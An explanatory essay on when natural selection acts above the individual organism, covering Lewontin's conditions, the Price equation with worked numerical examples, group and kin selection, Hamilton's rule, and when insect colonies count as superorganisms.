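# Does natural selection operate above the individual? Superorganisms, corporations, self-replicating machines and AI

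## What does natural selection need in order to work?

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because entities with some traits survive or reproduce more than others and pass those traits on. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin explained it at length in *On the Origin of Species* a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young, and the young tend to have long legs too. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population.

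Darwin was writing about organisms, but little in the wolf story seems to depend on wolves. People have since seen the same process in insect colonies, competing companies, machines that might build copies of themselves, and AI systems. Whether they are right depends on what the process requires. Biologists usually answer with a short list of conditions, and philosophers have spent decades finding cases that the list gets wrong.

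### Three conditions

Most later writers start from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The first is variation, meaning that members of a population differ in body or behaviour. The second is that those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, which biologists call differences in fitness. The third is heredity, meaning that the success of offspring correlates with that of their parents. Lewontin argued that the population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

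The conditions for natural selection don't specify how traits are inherited, so they could be passed on by genes or by teaching. Scarcity isn't required either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster. An "individual" can be anything that varies, reproduces and has heritable traits, and Lewontin considered candidates from molecules to whole communities of species. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had already observed selection among molecules, in a test tube that contained no organisms. They mixed a copying enzyme with the building blocks of RNA, added an RNA molecule as a template, and let the copying run. Errors produced variants, some of which took over. When the mixture contained a substance that slows RNA synthesis, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes. Without the substance,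 both doubled every minute.

Lewontin was much less sure about most other units. He remarked that there was more than enough theory about selection above and below the individual organism, and almost no direct evidence. His conditions identify which things could evolve by natural selection, but finding out whether a given thing does requires empirical evidence.

Lewontin's earlier wording also needed correcting, because it required success itself to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) collected the counterexamples in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose that tall individuals have more children than short ones and that height runs in families, but that height makes no difference to success in the next generation. Average height has gone up, although success was not heritable. Parents therefore have to pass on the trait rather than their success, and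 Lewontin made that change in his later versions. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population, and no fixed degree of likeness is necessary.

The speed of reproduction also matters, not just the number of offspring. Suppose every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two days. Each individual has exactly two offspring, but A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of about 1.41, so nearly the whole population is soon type A.

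After these and other repairs, Godfrey-Smith defined evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates and that their offspring inherit. He chose the word "causes" to exclude traits that merely correlate with reproductive success.

### Replicators and interactors

In Lewontin's scheme, the same kind of thing varies, reproduces and resembles its parents. The biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull instead distinguished two roles. A replicator is the thing copied. Hull defined it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as an entity that passes on its structure largely intact. Dawkins called the second role a vehicle, and Hull called it an interactor. The encyclopedia's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that deals with its environment directly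 and as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators leave more copies than others.

In human evolution, genes are the replicators and the interactor is usually the whole person. A bacterium that divides in two might count as both. The distinction is useful when people disagree about whether selection "acts on" something large, because they may be talking about different roles. A group of animals could flourish or die out as a unit, which would make it an interactor, even though only its members' genes pass intact from one generation to the next. For a company, one would ask both what other companies copy from it and whether it succeeds or fails as a whole.

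Dawkins thought that selection needs replicators. Godfrey-Smith once found the two-role scheme helpful but later came to think it mistaken as a general account, as he explains in *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014), a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology. Animals that reproduce sexually do not copy themselves, yet their populations evolve because offspring resemble their parents. Particles passed intact down the generations are only one way of producing that resemblance. Godfrey-Smith seems right about what selection strictly requires, though the replicator vocabulary is still useful for finding where in a system the heredity lies.

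### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had turned to evolutionary theory in London, published an equation for how much a population will change, which verbal conditions do not specify. He had ambitions for it well beyond biology. In *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written in about 1971 and published only after his death, he hoped for one model to cover chemical, sociological and genetical selection and "every other kind".

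The derivation takes a few lines, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, goes through it step by step. Give each parent a trait value z and a number of offspring w. Write z̄ and w̄ for the averages of these over all parents, and E for the operation of averaging over parents. Let Δz be the amount by which a parent's offspring differ, on average, from that parent. To find the average trait among the offspring, count each parent's brood once for every member:

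z̄′ = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄

Now subtract the old average z̄ and separate the part that contains Δz:

z̄′ − z̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Hence:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term is the selection part. It is positive when parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is the transmission part, and it picks up every systematic difference between parents and their own young. (For individuals living in groups, biologists use a version with two levels.)

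Take four entities with traits 0, 0, 1 and 1, which leave 1, 1, 1 and 3 offspring.

| Parent | Trait | Number of offspring | Offspring trait, faithful copying | Offspring trait, half the deviation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

(The last two means are taken over the six offspring.) The average of w times z is 4/4 = 1, and the product of their averages is 1.5 × 0.50 = 0.75, so the covariance is 0.25. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.17. With faithful copying the transmission part is zero, so the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, since four of the six have trait 1.

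Suppose instead that offspring keep only half of their parent's deviation from 0.50. The offspring of a 0 are then at 0.25, and the offspring of a 1 are at 0.75. The selection part is still 0.17, because the parents and their numbers of offspring are the same as before. The transmission part is now −0.08, so the mean rises only to 0.58. If offspring kept none of the deviation, the transmission part would be −0.17, and the mean would stay at 0.50 no matter how much the parents differed in their numbers of offspring.

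Lewontin's conditions appear in the formula. The selection part equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line relating relative success to the trait. Gardner reads this result as Darwin's basic argument in mathematical form. In the example, the variance is 0.25. Parents with trait 1 average two offspring and parents with trait 0 average one. Dividing this difference of one offspring by the mean of 1.5 gives a slope of 0.67, and multiplying the slope by the variance again gives 0.17. The selection part is zero if the trait does not vary or has no link to reproduction.

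The equation also explains how all three conditions on the verbal list can hold while the population's average stays the same. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, a population has three short members of height 1 and three tall ones of height 2. Each has one offspring just like itself, except for one tall member, which has four tall offspring and three short ones. On average, tall parents have more offspring than short parents, and their offspring are taller. Yet the mean height is 1.5 in both generations, because the selection part of the equation is +0.25 and the transmission part is −0.25. They cancel because the parent with the most offspring is also the only one with offspring of a different height from its own. Something similar could happen wherever the most successful members of a population are the hardest to copy.

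### What the equation leaves open

Parent 4 may have had three offspring because its trait helped it, or because a storm destroyed the other parents' eggs. The numbers are the same in both cases, so with faithful copying the equation gives a rise of 0.17 either way. The trait may also do nothing itself but accompany another trait that does help, which biologists call hitchhiking, and the covariance would still be there. The equation describes the change but cannot by itself show that selection on this trait caused it. Godfrey-Smith therefore puts causation into his definition in words, since no formula then available seemed to him to capture it.

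The philosopher Samir Okasha tried to separate selection from chance by splitting each entity's success into the number of offspring one would expect and the deviation from that number, which he treated as chance. Godfrey-Smith objected that an entity can also hit its expected number by accident. It can also be unclear what number to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a population in which one type leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold ones, while the other type does the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. If the first type becomes more common in a warm year, whether that counts as selection or luck within Price's framework depends on whether the theorist counts the weather towards expected success. More recently, *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes work that gives Price's equation a causal reading by asking what would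 follow if someone intervened on the trait. Any such reading needs knowledge of causes that the offspring counts do not contain.

Other critics think the Price equation is empty. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that they like to compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. They consider both always true but no help to anyone. Frank answers that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same quantity in a more revealing form. Gardner adds that a child who has never seen football does need to be told that the aim is to outscore the other side. The defenders have the stronger case on definitions, because a formula that separates selection from everything else helps us decide whether an unfamiliar process is selection at all. But Frank grants that the bare equation does not contain enough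 information to predict how a population will change over several rounds.

If entities with trait 1 always leave two offspring, entities with trait 0 always leave one, and copying is exact, then a population that starts with half its members carrying trait 1 will have 67% after one generation, then 80%, 89% and 94%. Each increase is smaller than the last because there are fewer 0s left to displace. Exact copying produces no new traits, so once the 0s are gone, selection has no variation to act on and the population stops changing.

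### One-off and cumulative selection

It is therefore not obvious how a process like this could produce an eye. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries thought that it could not, and in 1906 he called natural selection "only a sieve". Some kinds of selection fit that description well. If a disease kills more of type B than of type A in a population where nobody reproduces, the proportions shift and the survivors are hardier on average, but there is no new generation to inherit anything. This is one-off selection, which Godfrey-Smith regards as a fragment of evolution by natural selection, insufficient on its own.

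In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a star that explodes soon after forming is less likely to be around for us to see. The stars we see are in that sense a selected sample. But a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect to find complex mechanisms in stars for burning longer. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (2006), the economists Hodgson and Knudsen draw a related distinction between "subset selection", which only removes some existing entities, and "generative selection", in which new entities arise by copying.

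Cumulative selection, in which each generation builds on the gains it inherited, can produce complex traits that sorting existing variants cannot. *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains why. Suppose an eye needs many genetic changes, and a few animals in a population have all but one of them. The last mutation completes the eye only if it occurs in one of those animals. If the mutation occurs once in a million births, and ten such animals are born each generation, the wait will be about 100,000 generations. If the incomplete version is already useful, say for telling light from dark, selection may spread it until a million such animals are born each generation, which shortens the wait to about one generation. Mutation still supplies the final step, but selection has increased the number of animals in which that step can complete the eye. This is why Godfrey-Smith prefers to think of selection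 as an amplifier as much as a filter.

The amplification has to happen repeatedly. The Greek philosopher Empedocles imagined that all sorts of creatures appeared at the beginning of the world and the monsters perished. That is variation followed by selection, but it happened only once. Darwin's advance was to propose that the process repeats, with the survivors of each round providing the raw material for the next.

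Selection over many generations requires more faithful heredity than selection over one. In the example of the four entities, the mean still rose from 0.50 to 0.58 when offspring kept only half of their parent's deviation. But at that rate, less than a thousandth of the original deviation is left in a line of descent after ten generations. A population can respond to selection in every generation without accumulating any lasting change, if each gain fades before the next one arrives. This is why Yudkowsky's list of what complex adaptations require is longer than Lewontin's.

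### More and less Darwinian

A yes-or-no test for natural selection would group very different populations together, because heredity can be weak or strong and selection can be brief or prolonged. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* instead places each population along several dimensions, as O'Connor (2012) describes in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Populations that score high on every dimension are paradigm cases, the ones that can evolve new and useful structures, while others are marginal.

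One dimension is copying fidelity, or how exactly a trait is reproduced from one generation to the next. When fidelity is very low, copying errors in each generation undo what the last one gained, which biologists call error catastrophe. Perfect fidelity would also stall evolution, because copying errors are one source of new variation.

Continuity is high when a small change in a trait causes only a small change in fitness. A population can then improve in small steps, because a slightly altered version of something that works will usually work about as well. When continuity is low, a slight change can drastically reduce fitness, so a parent's success is a poor guide to how well slightly different offspring will do.

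Natural selection also needs reproductive success to depend on the entity's own traits. This is true when an animal's long limbs help it outrun predators, but not when it survives because lightning struck its neighbour instead. If differences in reproduction are mostly due to luck, a population may change a lot from one generation to the next without becoming better at anything.

Godfrey-Smith also lists the abundance of variation and the strength of competition within the population, and says that the list is incomplete. Lewontin had shown selection at work among bacteria with food to spare, so selection can occur without competition. This is compatible with the narrower claim, defended in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of the paradigm cases.

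The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give several examples of marginal cases in *The Selfish Machine*. Empires grow or shrink partly through their own strengths, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced. Most computer viruses multiply readily but hardly vary. Cells in a growing body divide at different rates, but for reasons that have little to do with which cells are fitter. A strict reading of Lewontin's conditions might include some of these cases and exclude others. The map shows how each one falls short and what would have to change for it to become more Darwinian.

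The map's weak point is measurement. An organism's offspring may inherit some traits exactly and others hardly at all, so it is hard to give its fidelity a single number. O'Connor raises the same problem for continuity. Suppose that small changes in a trait always have moderate effects in one population, while in another half of the possible changes have no effect and the other half have drastic ones. The averages could be equal, though the two populations would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith responds by scoring populations only as high, intermediate or low, and by treating the map as an aid to thinking. O'Connor replies that coarser scores do not help with a case like this and that adding more dimensions would take away the map's simplicity, but still finds it useful for the big picture. Coarse scores seem acceptable for comparing things as different as bacteria and stars, but they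 may not help much with two populations that lie close together on the map.

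## When can selection act on groups and colonies?

Groups of animals differ, and some grow while others die out. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards based a theory of animal numbers on this. Most animal populations stay fairly constant, and Wynne-Edwards (1964), in *Population Control in Animals*, attributed this to social behaviour that limits breeding before the animals use up their food. Territories, pecking orders and mass displays would let animals gauge how crowded they were and breed less when numbers were high. Wynne-Edwards recognised that selection among individuals should work against restraint, since an animal that holds back leaves fewer young than it could. He argued that restraint lasts because populations without it ruin their food supply and go extinct.

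Group selection is selection caused by some groups surviving or reproducing more than others. In a 1997 interview for Web of Stories, *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, the biologist John Maynard Smith recalled that his friends and colleagues fully accepted the idea that it regulates populations, except for the population geneticists and a few sceptics such as the ornithologist David Lack. They worried that selection within a group could undo restraint in breeding. Suppose every bird in a flock breeds below its limit, and then one hatches that doesn't. It leaves more young than its neighbours, the young inherit the habit, and restraint may vanish from the flock well before the food runs out. Dawkins later called this "subversion from within", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes it as the major weakness that biologists of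 the 1960s saw in group selection.

Maynard Smith modelled the argument mathematically in 1964 with imaginary mice that live in haystacks. One fertilised female founds a colony in each haystack, her descendants breed there, and eventually all the mice disperse and mix. Some mice carry a gene for docility and others carry one for aggression. He found that selection between haystacks could favour docility, but only if the mice within a haystack were genetically very similar and the haystacks differed from one another. That is why each colony in the model has a single founding mother. He thought that Wynne-Edwards's animals mostly did not live in such groups, and concluded that the theory was false.

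Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* points out that Maynard Smith's haystack model assumed that if even one of a colony's founding genes was for aggression, aggression would have completely replaced docility by the time the mice dispersed. If docile mice had been at a milder disadvantage within each haystack, selection between haystacks could have had more effect.

George Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that showing a trait benefits the group is not enough to show that selection among groups produced it. A herd of fast deer may survive better than a herd of slow ones, but each deer is fast because speed helped its own ancestors escape, and the herd's safety is a by-product. Apparent restraint can also benefit the individual, since a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could may raise more chicks than one that lays more than it can feed.

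The two men had shown that group selection needs special circumstances, not that it is impossible. They had also shown that biologists had been invoking it without checking for those circumstances.

### Selection between groups and within them

The Price equation can show how much selection happens at each level. Take the groups themselves as the entities, and suppose that they all start at the same size. A group's trait P is the proportion of its members that are altruists, meaning individuals that lower their own reproduction to raise that of others. Its success W is the average number of offspring per member. The equation then reads:

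change in mean P = Cov(W, P)/w̄ + E(WΔP)/w̄

In the earlier examples, the second term picked up imperfect copying between parents and offspring. Here ΔP is the change in the proportion of altruists inside one group. If individuals copy themselves exactly, that proportion can change only because altruists and non-altruists in the group leave different numbers of offspring, and WΔP turns out to equal the covariance between success and altruism among the group's members. So the transmission part at the level of groups is the selection part at the level of individuals:

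change in mean P = Cov(W, P)/w̄ + E(Cov within each group)/w̄

The first term is selection between groups, and the second is the average selection within them.

The best-known example comes from *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Gildenhuys (2003) reprints the numbers in *The Evolution of Altruism*. There are two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. Each individual would have 10 offspring without altruism. Each altruist gives up one and provides benefits worth five extra offspring, spread equally over the other 99 members of its group. An altruist in the first group gets help from 19 others and has 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring, while a non-altruist in that group gets help from 20 and gives up none.

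| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Altruists have fewer offspring than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. Their overall share rises because most of them live in the group that grows faster. The groups average 10.8 and 13.2 offspring per member against an overall mean of 12, so the covariance between groups is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Divided by 12, this contributes +0.030 to the change in the altruists' overall share. The covariance within each group is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1.05) = −0.168, which contributes −0.014 after the same division. The two contributions add up to the observed rise of 0.016.

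The result depends on the groups being different. If both had started with 50 altruists, there would be no selection between them, and the altruists' share would drop to 47.8%. The groups also can't stay separate permanently, because the altruists' share falls within each group every generation and they would eventually disappear. In Sober and Wilson's model, the members therefore periodically return to a common pool and form new groups.

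Gildenhuys thinks that this model contains no group selection among the subgroups. He first objects that Sober and Wilson never use a value for "group fitness" in their calculation. They work out the offspring of altruists and non-altruists in each group and add them up. On his reading, a gene for altruism has different effects depending on who else is in the group. This objection doesn't settle much, because the Price equation does use group productivity and gives the same 51.6%, so the arithmetic is compatible with either account of the causes.

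His other complaint is more serious. Groups in the model don't produce groups. They produce individuals, which go back into the pool, so a successful group has no offspring groups that resemble it. In the terms of the previous section, such groups could be interactors, but they have no heredity of their own. And if the pool next divides evenly, with 51.6% altruists in each new group, their share falls to about 49.4% and the gain is gone. Something has to keep sorting altruists together. (In human groups shared customs might do it, which is the idea behind cultural group selection.)

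The first term of the equation also has a problem. Gardner and Grafen note in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) that if some groups happen to contain more animals with good eyesight, part of the selection for eyesight will show up as selection between groups, even if the animals never interact. A positive covariance between groups is therefore only a reason to look for group selection in any interesting sense, and Williams's point about deer still applies.

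### Hens in shared cages

The poultry geneticist William Muir deliberately made groups the units of selection. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who keeps the most productive individuals may be selecting the most aggressive hens. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead caged the daughters of each father together as a sire family, and kept or rejected the whole family based on its performance. He started in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, and maintained an unselected line in one-bird cages for comparison.

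Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348. The number of eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237, partly because more hens survived and partly because the living hens laid more often (on 68% of days, up from 52%). Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir. He suggested that beak-trimming might no longer be necessary.

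A change that large leaves little doubt that selection on groups can work under the right conditions. But Muir created those conditions himself. He kept each family together in cages, which stopped the families from mixing, and he chose which families would breed. Because the groups were families, the hens are an equally good example of the next theory. A companion paper with the same main title (Craig and Muir, 1996) describes the line as selected on the performance of kin in groups.

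### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the year of the haystack model, the biologist William Hamilton published a different explanation of altruism. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative may be helping copies of itself, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. The gene spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the recipient in offspring, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins in a species like ours, which is the basis of the remark attributed to J. B. S. Haldane that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins.

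Maynard Smith recalled that the term "kin selection" came out of an evening's conversation at Oxford with Lack and the zoologists Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. They agreed that Hamilton was right and Wynne-Edwards was wrong, and wanted separate names so that people would not confuse the two ideas. For some time biologists treated kin selection and group selection as rivals. Most now regard them as two ways of dividing up the same evolutionary change, and *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) gives the derivation.

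It starts from the covariance between an individual's success and its genes. Instead of splitting this into parts between and within groups, one fits an equation that predicts each individual's offspring from its own genes and from the average genes of its social partners. The slope on its own genes is −c, and the slope on its partners' genes is b. The slope relating partners' genes to its own is r. Substituting these into the Price equation gives

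w̄ × change in mean = (rb − c) × Var(p)

where p is 1 for carriers of the gene and 0 for everyone else. The gene therefore spreads exactly when rb is greater than c.

The same formula applies to Sober and Wilson's two groups. The cost is 1 and the benefit is 5. On average, 67.7% of an altruist's groupmates are altruists, against 32.3% of a non-altruist's, and r is the difference, 0.354. That makes rb 1.77, which exceeds the cost of 1. The variance is 0.25, so the formula gives (1.77 − 1) × 0.25/12 = 0.016, as before.

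| Way of splitting the change | Part favouring altruism | Part opposing altruism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By groups | Between groups, +0.030 | Within groups, −0.014 | +0.016 |
| By kin selection | Help from partners, +0.037 | Cost of helping, −0.021 | +0.016 |

The individuals in this example need not be relatives in the everyday sense. Here r reflects the fact that altruists live mostly among other altruists, and altruism spreads whenever r is above 0.2. In nature, the most common reason for a high r is that families live together, which is also why each of Maynard Smith's haystacks had to be founded by a single mother.

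The equivalence holds only if every individual belongs to exactly one group, because the group version doesn't work otherwise. Ant colonies meet this condition, but in many species each animal interacts with its own set of neighbours, and only the kin version applies. Its defenders add that it is easier to use on real organisms, and biologists have applied it more widely. Birch and Okasha doubt that either version is inherently better, given how similar they are, and that seems fair. Biologists who choose different versions can still agree about what happened to the genes.

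### The argument over whether the rule holds

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in the journal *Nature*, writing that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Wilson had been one of the theory's best-known supporters. In March 2011, 137 researchers signed a reply accusing the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Another group of critics answered that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions.

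Birch and Okasha found that the two sides were using different versions of the rule. In what they call the special version, b and c are fixed payoffs, and the rule is exact only if payoffs add up. Suppose that helping costs 2 and gives the partner 3, and that when both partners help, each gets a bonus of 2. If r is 1/2, then rb is 1.5, which is less than the cost, so the rule predicts that helping will decline. But a helper's partner is also a helper at least half the time, so the bonus is worth at least 1 on average. That is more than the shortfall of 0.5, so helping spreads. Nowak and his colleagues were right that this version often fails.

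Their opponents had the general version in mind, where b and c are the fitted slopes. That version is always true because the slopes include the effect of any bonus, but this means b and c are no longer fixed properties of the behaviour. They can shift as the gene becomes more common, so a behaviour may satisfy the rule when rare and violate it later. In some models, making partners more closely related also raises the cost relative to the benefit, and so makes cooperation less likely to evolve. The general version does bring very different models under one description, so Nowak and his colleagues went too far when they replied that a rule with such changeable terms explains nothing. But like the Price equation from which it comes, it does not by itself identify what caused the change. Most working biologists use a third version, an approximation that holds when selection is weak and the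 effects of genes simply add together.

In eusocial species, such as ants, termites and some bees and wasps, workers give up their own reproduction to help others reproduce. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, examined the 2010 model of how this evolves and concluded that it neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused them of distorting the model and adding hypothetical features irrelevant to real insects.

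By the end of the exchange, though, the two sides disagreed less. *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (Queller, Rong and Liao, 2015) reports that Nowak and Allen now said the 2010 paper was never meant to dismiss relatedness, only to argue that among species where relatedness is equally high, other factors decide which become eusocial. Queller and his colleagues answered that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule, because if r is the same in all these species, only b and c can explain why some become eusocial and others don't.

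Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of an organism's success. It adds the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to the organism's own reproduction. Several recent papers proposed replacing it in textbooks with a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026) replied in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the supposed problems with inclusive fitness rest on misunderstanding, and that where the rival seems to predict correctly, two errors have cancelled out. The dispute doesn't affect the requirement, shared by the kin and group accounts, that the benefits of altruism go mostly to other carriers of the gene.

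### When is a colony a superorganism?

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler applied the word "superorganism" in 1911 to insect colonies with distinct castes. Later writers extended it to any group for which between-group selection outweighs within-group selection. Sober and Wilson's second group might qualify by that standard, since the between-group effect (+0.030) is larger than the within-group effect (−0.014), but few people would consider its 80 altruists and 20 freeloaders a single organism.

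Gardner and Grafen give a stricter test. They separate group selection, which is a change in gene frequencies, from group adaptation, which is the shaping of a group's features as if to maximise the group's reproduction. Group selection can happen without group adaptation. To find out when group adaptation happens, they treat each group as an agent trying to maximise its expected reproductive success, and ask whether this correctly predicts what genes will do. For instance, if every group is already doing as well as possible, no gene should be changing in frequency and no rare variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall equally short of the best, some rare variant should be able to spread. They list six such correspondences, which Grafen had already established for individual organisms.

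For groups in general, all six fail, and Sober and Wilson's example shows why. The most productive possible group consists entirely of altruists, who have 14 offspring each. A single non-altruist among 99 altruists has 15 offspring, while the altruists have slightly under 14 each. Non-altruists can therefore invade even the most productive group, so its members' genes won't behave as if the group's success were all that mattered.

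This account works if there is no selection within groups, which Gardner and Grafen found can happen in two ways. The first is clonality, in which all members are genetically identical, so selection has no variation within the group to act on. All six correspondences then hold, and the mathematics is the same as for an individual organism. The second is repression of competition, in which members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success. Four of the six correspondences then hold. The other two do not, because a better group might need several different variants to come together, which is not guaranteed to happen.

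Every real colony has some internal selection. So does every real organism, since some genes get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, yet biologists still find it useful to treat animals as wholes. Gardner and Grafen propose treating groups the same way when internal selection is negligible, which they think is true of some species but clearly not most. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, re-examined the conditions for group adaptation and argued that the links between selection and optimisation can be understood in two ways, with different implications for groups. The strict criterion is the better guide here because it explains why internal conflict matters, but using it is a choice about what "adaptation" should mean.

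Honeybees are Gardner and Grafen's example of repression. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat nearly all of these eggs, which is known as policing. The standard explanation, from Francis Ratnieks in 1988, rests on relatedness. A worker shares 1/2 of her genes with her own son and 1/4 with a son of the queen. She shares 3/8 with a sister's son if the two workers have the same father, but only 1/8 if they don't. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker would therefore pass on the most genes by laying her own eggs, but she also passes on more if the queen's eggs survive instead of other workers' eggs. Because workers eat each other's eggs, hardly any of them reproduce.

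Policing, then, evolved because of something like nepotism among workers, not because it was good for the colony. It removes the competition that would otherwise keep the colony from evolving as a unit, so it had to evolve before the colony could adapt as one. Gardner and Grafen conclude that such mechanisms cause group adaptation and cannot themselves be group adaptations.

They also think a sterile caste is not enough for a group to evolve as a unit, because sterile workers can still be in conflict with the queen over how many males and females to raise. In ants, bees and wasps with a once-mated queen, a worker shares 3/4 of her genes with a sister and 1/4 with a brother, whereas the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. A sterile caste isn't necessary either, because a clonal group can evolve as a unit even if every member breeds.

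### Monogamy and the point of no return

If a worker's interests differ from her queen's, it is puzzling that workers gave up breeding. The evidence points to monogamy as the explanation. Hughes and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2008 that ancestral monogamy was the key to the evolution of eusociality. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) reports that biologists now widely accept that the fully committed form of eusociality has arisen only in lineages where queens mated with a single male.

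Hamilton's reasoning explains why this would matter. A female who leaves to breed has offspring that each carry half of her genes. If she stays and her mother has mated only once, the siblings she raises also carry half of her genes on average (3/4 for sisters and 1/4 for brothers). Selection then favors staying as soon as she can raise slightly more siblings than she could have raised offspring. If her mother has mated equally with two males, the average falls to 3/8, and she must raise a third more siblings than offspring to pass on as many genes. With many fathers, she must raise nearly twice as many. Ecology determines how many siblings a helper can raise, and Wilson and Bert Hölldobler had argued that ecological factors, rather than relatedness, were the main drivers of eusociality. Monogamy alone is not enough, since most monogamous species have no workers, but it seems to make a modest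 ecological advantage sufficient.

The many mates of honeybee queens are not a counterexample, because the conditions that led colonies to become committed to eusociality can differ from those that keep them committed. In obligately eusocial species, an insect's caste is fixed permanently early in development, and a worker can no longer leave to found her own colony. Gardner and Grafen's original model assumed that group members were interchangeable, so it did not cover the colonies for which Wheeler coined the term "superorganism". Twyman and Gardner modelled colonies in which one queen does all the breeding and the workers are sterile.

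All six correspondences held whether the colony was shaped by the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both. When workers' genes play a part, the queen must be related to the workers, because they are sterile and a gene that makes better workers can reach the next generation only through her. Any relatedness above zero is enough. Once castes are irreversible, a queen can take more mates, and so lower the relatedness among her workers, without breaking up the colony. Selection will favour extra mates if they give her enough sperm to produce a larger workforce.

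However, the model holds only if one queen does all the breeding. If some workers lay eggs or there is a second queen, selection within the colony returns and all six correspondences fail. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that such a monopoly is rare and that researchers have described it only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species workers can still lay male eggs, and ant colonies with several queens are fairly common. Few social insect colonies therefore match the theory exactly, but honeybee colonies come close enough for most purposes because their workers police one another.

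### How new individuals evolve

Animal bodies arose in a similar way, through a transition in individuality, an evolutionary change in which formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that selection acts on. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and some animals formed colonies with workers and queens. Biologists call a transition fraternal when it unites relatives and egalitarian when it unites unrelated partners, as in the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell.

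Animal bodies have the same two safeguards. Most animals begin life as one cell, so their cells are genetically identical apart from new mutations. Their cells are also divided into the germline, which can found the next generation, and the soma, which cannot, much as a colony is divided into queen and workers. Selection at the lower level still never disappears completely. A mutant cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop will outgrow its neighbours and cause cancer.

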